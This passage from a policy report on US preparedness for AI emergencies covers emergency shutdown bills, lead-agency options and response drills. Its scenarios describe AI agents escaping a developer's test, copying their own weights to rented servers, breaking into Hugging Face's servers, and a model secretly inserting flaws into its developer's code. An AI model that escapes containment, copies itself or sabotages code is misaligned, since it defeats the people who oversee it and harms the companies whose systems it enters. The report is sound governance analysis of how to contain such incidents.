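The foreign company disconnects it just after midnight, 22 hours after the first call. Under the longest deadline Ortega's rule allows, the developer would not yet have had to make that call. The disk holds a complete set of weights, and its records show a connection to a fourth server. On Wednesday two reservists with security clearances arrive to help the analyst work out where else the agent might have gone. On Thursday night a cloud company that received CISA's warning finds the fourth server, where a copy is running slowly on rented chips, and shuts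 it down.

The developer wants to restart its tests on Friday. The plan gives that decision to a recovery officer who took no part in the response and has four conditions:

- Responders have accounted for every machine in the logs.
- The developer and the affected companies have replaced every password the agent could have seen.
- Ten days have passed without any matching activity.
- CAISI has tested the developer's repaired containment.

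On day 14, the recovery officer confirms all four, the director ends the emergency, and the developer restarts. The recovery officer checks again after 30 and 90 days, in case a dormant copy has become active.

The plan would fail if the fourth server were in a country whose government wanted to keep the weights. Responders would then be dealing with a theft, and the recovery officer's first condition might never be met. At best, they could end the emergency and assign a permanent team to watch for the copy. The plan also creates no new powers, so if the developer or a hosting company had refused to act, the director would have needed a warrant or one of the doubtful emergency statutes.

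### Stale plans and unmeasurable harm

A sceptic could argue that a plan for an event nobody has seen will be out of date before anyone uses it, and there is some evidence for this. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues cited the White House pandemic office as an example of federal preparedness, and a year later it had almost no staff. LawAI also prefers building flexible capacity to preparing for a fixed set of scenarios, since nobody knows how AI crises will unfold.

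Some parts of a plan go out of date faster than others. Phone numbers go out of date within months, and technical triggers may last only until the next big jump in what models can do. Rules such as "disconnect first" or "the people who ran the response don't decide when it is over" should last much longer. Someone could test the phone numbers every month and review the triggers whenever a developer releases a much stronger model. This is a part-time job for one or two people, and it would cost little even if most of their revisions turned out to be wrong.

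The objection that nobody can yet measure severity is harder to answer. The two levels in the example rely on facts an engineer can report instead of measuring severity, but they would miss some serious incidents. A model that had spent months secretly putting flaws into its developer's code might never set off an alert, because nobody would know it had done anything unauthorised.

Simple levels also can't justify the most drastic measures. Before shutting down a regional power grid to stop an AI, a president would want to know how much harm the AI was about to do, which no test can currently predict. A plan can still specify who gives the president that estimate, who argues against it, and how soon the president must reconsider the order.

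## What new emergency powers have been proposed?

Several proposals from 2026 would let officials order a developer to stop a dangerous model, but none had become law by early December. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model's training, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. This power would help if a developer refused to cooperate, but it would help much less in judging whether a model is dangerous enough to stop or in dealing with copies running on someone else's computers.

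### The main proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill would give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary alone. The Secretary would consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

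The sponsors have since updated the bill. The additions include a new Office of AI Security, penalties for near misses and broader incident reporting, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for corporate risk managers. The emergency powers described here come from the July text.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. It would also create a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement doesn't name the official who would hold that power.

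California had released its own recommendations a day earlier. They include powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January, according to Bureau of AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. He wants the government to be able to block risky training and suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

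| Proposal | Who would hold the power | Trigger | What they could order | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A halt to training, release or internal use, or limits on them | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court | In House committee at last report |
| SAFE AI Act | A federal official whom the announcement doesn't name | "Serious and immediate danger" | Stopping a model | Sponsors promise due process | Outline only |
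| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency | Immediate shutdown | Left to the legislature | Recommendations only |
| Amodei's outline | The federal government | Risky training | Blocking the training | Left to Congress | A company executive's proposal |

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. If the bill is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

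### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. To issue one, the Secretary would need only a preliminary judgement that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time.

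The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must share the evidence and justify the order, but can choose the hearing officer. A provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must replace it with a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

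A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The weakest part of the bill is that courts couldn't review a provisional order before there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary withdrew a provisional order after 18 days, the length of the June order on Anthropic's models, a judge might never examine the evidence for it. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days, but a committee couldn't lift it.

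The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not stretch export controls or the Defense Production Act to do so. But the rule might make the FBI hesitate to seize servers in a criminal case, since a developer could argue that the agents were acting on the danger and using the crime as a pretext.

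### When is a model dangerous enough?

Whoever holds the power would decide what counts as a "serious and immediate danger." The FRONTIER Act's definition looks more measurable. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: help somebody develop or release a weapon in ways that public sources don't, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

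The July attack on Hugging Face is a good test of both standards. Suppose OpenAI had realised on 12 July that its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers and had told the government, but wanted to let its tests finish.

The danger was immediate, because the break-in was under way. It is harder to say whether it was serious. Nobody was hurt, but many companies download AI models from Hugging Face, and agents that altered those files could have spread the damage widely. One official might order a shutdown that afternoon while another might wait for signs of tampering, and both could defend their decision under the SAFE AI Act's wording.

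Under the FRONTIER Act, the agents' conduct clearly qualifies, since they were carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. The Secretary would then have to predict the harm. For the harm to reach $1 billion, the agents would probably have had to alter a popular file that many companies then installed before anyone noticed. OpenAI's lawyers could call that speculation, while the Secretary could point out that the agents were already running their own code on dozens of servers. The bill doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, so one Secretary might consider a 1% chance of a billion-dollar loss material and the next might not.

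The numbers are precise, but before any harm happens an official can only guess whether a model will cause that much. They are still useful because they would exclude an incident like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The Secretary would also have to explain how so many people could get hurt, and a hearing could test that explanation.

Better measurements would help, but they may not be available soon. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology found in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the evaluations of severe risks in a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June depend on methods that don't exist yet. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that, within six months, federal agencies set hazard levels for AI like those they already set for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Officials would test the levels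 against real incidents and attach safeguards to each, so they could make many of the difficult judgments before an emergency.

A simpler trigger would work sooner. Officials could order a pause if an AI had taken unauthorised actions on another company's computers and its developer couldn't show that the AI had stopped. The July attack would have met that test on the first day. Some trivial incidents might meet it too, so this trigger should justify only a short pause, perhaps 48 hours. A longer order would require an estimate of the harm. The FRONTIER Act already has two stages, so Congress could fairly easily add such a trigger to the first.

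The bill also gives auditors too long to report during an attack. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors, who would have to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk as soon as practicable and within 72 hours at most. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face lasted about that long.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so some dangerous models may fall outside it. The Under Secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it, even though it may need to go down as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

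Amodei's proposal differs in that officials would block training before anything had gone wrong. They would usually have weeks to decide, but they would have to predict the abilities of a model that didn't exist yet. Congress would also have to define how much better a model must be to count as "much stronger".

### Carrying out the order

None of these orders would work unless the developer could stop its model. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*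 (2026). If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act unchanged, two departments would have similar powers, but one of the two laws would make its own procedure exclusive.

A company may have a way to shut down an AI system without knowing that it works. Bureau of AI advises companies to record who can disable each system, how long that takes and what else would stop working, and then to hold drills. California's recommendations pair the shutdown power with verified containment measures. The FRONTIER Act would make developers write an incident response plan, but the July text doesn't require them to test a shutdown. The Under Secretary could add that requirement by regulation, and probably should.

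A shutdown could also harm the hospitals, banks and other customers that depend on the model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular users, uses or ways of accessing the model, so an order could stop agents with internet access while letting hospitals keep using it. This would work only if the developer could tell its customers apart. In June, Anthropic couldn't do so by nationality. Developers could prepare by keeping a list of critical customers and an older model ready for them.

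An order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It probably wouldn't bind a hosting company that had an escaped copy on its servers, so responders would have to deal with that copy as they would with stolen weights.

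### The objections

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large AI companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The concern has some basis, since large developers can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones. Anthropic's own draft bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same numbers, but it came out three months before Anthropic's draft, and California had used the same figures in its 2025 law, so the match is weak evidence that Anthropic wrote the rules.

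The FRONTIER Act partly answers the objection by imposing its most expensive duty, continuous assessment by outside auditors, only on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Jacobs argues for the SAFE AI Act on the broader ground that companies currently write their own rules and no industry should police itself. A compulsory wait like the one Amodei suggests would slow the leading companies first, though it could also hold back a rival about to overtake them.

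Supporters of a shutdown power respond to the worry that officials would abuse it by saying that officials already have one in practice. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government used improvised authority against Anthropic in June without due process, and that Congress should therefore write proper rules. Rep. Ted Lieu likewise wants a "clear authority and process", according to his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. This is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and written reasons, but they apply only once the Secretary issues an order. If an official only threatened an order over the phone, a court would have no findings to review.

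The proposals also differ on how much to leave to the states. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors agree that states should be free to go further than federal law. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden so many state laws that Bullock thought it would do more harm than good as written.

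The July bill is narrower, stopping states from placing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The list doesn't include emergency shutdowns, so California could probably still create a power to order them, but the bill could block its plan for independent testing. The updated bill adds a federal floor for state laws, according to Bureau of AI, which may leave states more room.

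State and federal shutdown orders would rarely contradict each other, because a developer could obey both by stopping the model. A conflict is more likely when one government wants the model to keep running. California might shut down a model that NSA analysts were using to trace an attack, or that hospitals in Ohio relied on, and it would have little reason to know about either use. Requiring the state to call a named federal official before issuing the order would be an easy precaution, but Congress would first have to choose that official.

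## Should one agency lead, and which one?

The same team should probably deal with the AI itself in every AI emergency, but it is much less clear that this team should also run the whole response. None of the obvious candidates could do both today. CAISI knows frontier models well, but it has about 30 staff and can't give anyone orders. The FBI and CISA have people on duty all night and know how to run an incident, but they know much less about the models.

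There are three main positions. Some people want a single lead for all AI emergencies. Others would choose the lead by the type of harm and have AI experts support it. The third position, the administration's, is to coordinate from the White House and divide the work among agencies. Most proposals mix these, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

### A single lead for AI emergencies

Much of the work in the first few hours is the same in every AI emergency. Whether somebody has stolen a model, used it to build a weapon or lost control of it, an official has to reach the right engineer, make sure the company keeps its logs, find out what the model can do and decide whether to ask for it to be switched off. A team that had done this in a small incident would do it better in a later, bigger one. If the FBI handled these tasks after a theft, CISA after a hack and the health department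 after an outbreak, each could be doing them for the first time.

A single lead agency would give a developer one number to call before it knew what kind of emergency it had. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) asked for clear accountability in federal AI leadership, partly to protect critical infrastructure from AI systems that act on their own.

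The best-developed proposal for a lead agency came from CNAS in November 2025. It recommended making CAISI the "interagency lead for AI risks". Several agencies had started their own work on AI. CNAS thought all this work required deep technical expertise, and that CAISI was the natural place to gather it. CAISI would "complement, rather than replace" other agencies' knowledge of their own fields.

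CNAS also worked out a budget of $59.2 million a year. Most of it would pay for 100 staff, at about $342,000 each including benefits and overheads. The 100 posts include 20 evaluation scientists, ten cyber experts, ten biology experts and ten people to liaise with companies and other agencies. None is listed as an incident response job, although ten are marked only as "other".

That staff suits a centre of expertise, which is what CNAS was designing. Its separate chapter on incident response relies on updated CISA playbooks, an information-sharing centre and regular exercises, and doesn't put anyone in command. A working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council would separately write playbooks listing the government's powers and whom to alert. So CNAS supports a single lead for understanding AI, but its crisis plan looks more like a mixture of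 all three positions.

Leading on risk is a different job from leading a response. A risk lead spends months testing models and depends on companies' goodwill, since they share information voluntarily. A response lead may have to tell one of those companies, at any hour, to take its best product offline. If CAISI did that a few times, developers might become less willing to show it their next model. Staffing is also an obstacle, because keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about five people, or a sixth of CAISI's staff.

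The Federation of American Scientists would go further than CNAS. Its paper *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre called CAISI+, which would send rapid risk assessments directly to the president and the National Security Council during an emergency. By law, the centre's director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks. This would make CAISI much harder to ignore, but it wouldn't put CAISI in charge of the response.

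### A lead chosen by the type of harm

The government's existing plans mostly work this way. The FBI and CISA take the main roles after a cyberattack, and the health department leads the medical response to an outbreak.

The main argument for keeping this arrangement is that most of the work in a serious emergency, such as moving patients, restoring networks and talking to governors, has little to do with AI. Agencies that have done this work for years have the staff, money and legal powers for it, so they are better suited to run a pandemic response, for example, than an agency that specializes in testing models.

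AI use is also becoming too common to be a good basis for choosing the lead agency. Ordinary hackers already use AI to write their attack code. If any AI involvement put a special agency in charge, that agency might end up leading the response to nearly every major cyberattack. A rule could set how much AI involvement is required, but officials would have to apply it at the start of the response, with almost no evidence. CNAS itself warned that it may be unclear whether a cyber or biological incident involves AI at all.

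Most people who want CISA to lead belong in this camp. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would put CISA in charge of the AI industry's cybersecurity. Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, wants it to have the power to work with AI labs and infrastructure operators to fix the most dangerous software flaws, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Both proposals would expand CISA's role in cyber defence, but they don't apply to an outbreak.

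The weakness of this arrangement is that a busy lead agency can forget to call the supporting experts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it in June, but the results had little influence on the decision. If the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, could decide largely without it, the FBI could do the same. A plan could reduce this risk by requiring the lead agency to consult a named AI expert before any decision about the model involved, and to record its reasons if it rejects the advice.

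### Coordination from the White House

Switching off a leading model could affect the economy, the military and allied governments. That decision would probably reach the president regardless of the plan, and only the president can settle a dispute between two cabinet secretaries. Having a White House official coordinate from the start may therefore be quicker than having an agency try first and then ask for help.

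The administration favours sharing the work among several agencies because, officials say, AI affects so many industries. In November 2026 a White House spokesperson described the administration's cyber defence as a "whole-of-government approach" (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*).

A good argument against a single lead agency is that a warning has more ways to get through when several agencies are involved. In June, Amazon's warning about Anthropic's model reached the Treasury while the White House was keeping CAISI out of meetings. If CAISI had been the only place to report, the warning might not have got through. Agencies can also cooperate without one of them in charge, as NIST, CISA and the NSA did on October's guidance for runaway AI agents. And if one agency were in charge, others might stop paying attention to AI.

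But agreeing on the wording of a guide is much easier than agreeing on whether to disconnect a company during an attack. Sharing the work also hadn't prevented quarrels. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that when Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October, its task included reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The administration seems to have recognised the problem, since it put one person in charge of the force. Many agencies can take reports and offer advice while one person decides what to do next.

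### What the National Cyber Director could do in a crisis

The National Cyber Director looks like the natural White House coordinator. Congress created the office in 2021 because nobody in the White House had lasting responsibility for cyber policy. The director is supposed to coordinate the government's plans for responding to major cyberattacks, but can't command the agencies that carry them out.

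Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, argues that the Office of the National Cyber Director was failing its first big test with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed harder for action on AI-enabled hacking than the director at the time, Sean Cairncross, did. Neither man knew in advance that Trump would postpone signing the executive order on AI in May. Frazier partly blames the office's design. Its director has many duties but few independent powers, so the director's influence depends on how close he or she is to the president.

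In a crisis the director could call the agencies together, check that each knew its job and take disputes to the president. That would help on the first night if the agencies came. But the director couldn't order CISA to send a team or make the FBI disconnect a server. The office would also struggle to do much technical work itself. Trump's budget provided for 85 full-time employees at the office but cut its funding by $3 million, and Sabin reports that the office has shrunk during Trump's second term.

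Frazier wants Congress to give the director "lead responsibility" for devising and carrying out the response to emerging cyber risks. He compares this to the US trade representative, a White House post that Congress strengthened over nearly two decades until it had primary responsibility for trade policy. That precedent suggests Congress could strengthen the director's role, but that doing so might take years. Frazier's proposal also covers only cyber risks, so the director would have no obvious claim to lead the response if a chatbot helped someone start a disease outbreak.

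A former CISA official told Sabin that Jay Clayton's appointment as acting director could give him more influence over federal cybersecurity decisions. But the appointment is temporary, so the government shouldn't build a plan around it.

### The candidates compared

The table compares the seven main candidates. For CAISI, "legal authority" means the power to make others act. The NSA's exact staff numbers are secret.

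| Candidate | Legal authority | Technical staff | Round-the-clock operations | Secure channels | Relations with developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None | About 30, with strong knowledge of frontier models | None known | Probably limited | Close, through testing agreements |
| CISA | Can give orders to civilian agencies | Many cyber specialists, but it has lost about a third of its workforce | Yes | Yes | Some, from exercises and information sharing |
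| NSA | Can give orders to protect national security systems | Very large | Yes | Excellent | Security partnerships and model testing |
| FBI | Can investigate crimes and seize servers with a warrant | Many cyber investigators, probably few model experts | Yes | Yes | Developers call it after a crime |
| Energy Department | Emergency powers over electricity | Weapons scientists and supercomputer specialists | Yes, for energy and nuclear emergencies | Excellent | Research and computing agreements |
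| National Cyber Director | Can coordinate but not command | Small policy staff | None of its own | Yes | Contacts with senior executives |
| National Security Council | Relies on the president's powers | Mostly policy staff | Yes, through the White House Situation Room | Excellent | Contacts with senior executives |

CAISI mainly lacks money and standing. It has roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold's CNN report, and about a third of that money comes from a loan. Its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The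 bill would help CAISI survive, but $20 million is about a third of what CNAS recommended.

CISA is better prepared to run an incident, though it is short of people. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy under President Obama, told Axios in May that it lacked "the bench strength" to help shape policy on AI-enabled threats. Its staffing is now recovering. Sabin reports that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security checks in November, with at least 600 more hires planned. New staff will still need time to learn about frontier models. In June, some NSA teams already had Anthropic's Mythos, but officials were still considering whether to give CISA access (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*).

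The Energy Department is the most interesting of the less likely candidates, because it already handles dangerous technology and has scientists with security clearances. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed an AI evaluation programme there, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Some lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI from Commerce to Energy, War or State, according to Transformer, partly because Commerce's main job is to promote business. Energy could suit CAISI well, but the move would take time and wouldn't by itself create an emergency team. The department would also have little experience of the hospital or bank networks that an AI might attack.

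If the government had to choose a lead agency now, CISA would probably be the best choice for an AI-enabled cyberattack, and the FBI for a theft. Both would need CAISI's help within the first hour. The choice is harder when one type of incident turns into another.

### A hack with no hacker

Suppose a freight railway's dispatching system fails on a Monday and the railway reports a break-in. The FBI looks for the culprit while CISA helps restore the system. On Tuesday FBI agents find a rented server the intruder is using, and they leave it running to see who logs in. On Wednesday a CAISI analyst looks at the traffic and realises the intruder is an AI agent that escaped during a developer's test.

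The server was useful as bait for a human hacker, but the AI agent can keep running on it. It should have been disconnected as soon as anyone suspected an AI was acting alone. If an AI agency took over on Wednesday, its staff would have to learn that the server was still on, why the FBI had left it on and who else was relying on it. They might assume someone had already disconnected it and not ask.

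A single AI lead would cause this handover rather than prevent it, since nobody would call an AI agency about a broken railway system on Monday. Choosing the lead by type of harm works better if the FBI and CISA keep their roles and CAISI joins them, but the FBI would have to stop treating the case mainly as a criminal investigation. A White House coordinator could oversee all three, though one railway's computer trouble might not get the White House's attention for a day or two.

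It seems best to keep the original leads and change how they make decisions. Once anyone has good reason to suspect a runaway AI, a CAISI expert would join the team and review every decision still in effect, including any decision to leave a server running. This might take an hour, and the railway wouldn't have to start again with a new agency.

### A theft that becomes a biological threat

A theft is harder because the danger may appear months later. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March. The FBI investigates but has run out of leads by June. In September an intelligence officer learns that the group with the copy is asking it how to make a virus spread more easily, though nobody is ill yet.

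The FBI has an old theft case, and the health department has no outbreak to respond to. The biological plan lets officials prepare for a credible threat, but someone first has to connect the September report with the March theft and judge how much the model could help the group. CAISI may have tested this before the theft, but the health department may not know about the tests or have permission to see the results.

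This handover would probably fail without anyone noticing. The FBI might assume the intelligence agencies were watching the group, while those agencies assumed the FBI had told the health department. By the time a doctor saw the first patient, the government could have lost weeks of time to prepare tests and treatments.

A single AI lead would do much better here, because one team would have followed the stolen model since March and would know what the model could do and whom to warn. The National Security Council might also make the connection, but its staff have many other things to follow, and the White House is still rebuilding its biosecurity expertise. Once people fall ill, the health department should lead the medical response. The AI team would keep working on the model, so it wouldn't have to hand anything over.

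### What the disagreement comes down to

The two cases suggest that the same team should help in every AI emergency, but need not command the response. Its knowledge of the model would be useful in a theft, a hack or an outbreak, but it would lack useful knowledge of the hospitals or railways affected. Supporters of a single lead could reply that a team that isn't in command will be ignored, as CAISI was in June. That risk is the best reason to guarantee the team a place in the response, though the guarantee may not be enough to stop others from ignoring it.

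People also disagree about whether a weak lead agency is worse than none. It can be, because other agencies may step back, thinking somebody is handling the problem, and a company may report to the weak agency and wait for help that never comes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposed framework for testing models. The framework would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but wouldn't let it block one. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on how well CAISI could keep up.

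On the other hand, the UK's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers but still seems to have considerable influence, according to Transformer. It has more money, and other parts of the government work closely with it. So a lead agency doesn't need authority over everyone else, but it does need enough staff to answer calls and a quick way to reach someone who can give orders. Naming a lead agency that lacks these could do more harm than good.

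The last disagreement is about secrecy. An intelligence agency has secure communications, staff on duty all night and the best information on foreign thieves. But a lead agency has to speak to the public, and often to people without security clearances, including many engineers at AI companies. Some officials expected the NSA's secrecy rules to complicate even the testing of models. Those rules would be a bigger problem if a hospital needed to know within minutes what to disconnect.

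Clayton is a partial test of whether an intelligence chief can do the job in public. Ashley Gold reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Semafor, 2026) that he had received mostly positive reviews in Washington by mid-October. But he had been in the AI job for only two weeks by then. He had also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gave him more practice dealing with companies and the public than most intelligence chiefs have. In November a former CISA official told Sabin that the recent technology outages had exposed weaknesses in how the administration communicates about cybersecurity.

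Secrecy might be justified in the first days after a foreign government stole a model, while agents were still trying to find the copy. In an outbreak or a widespread network failure, people would have to act on what the spokesperson told them, and they would be less likely to if the spokesperson couldn't explain how the government knew.
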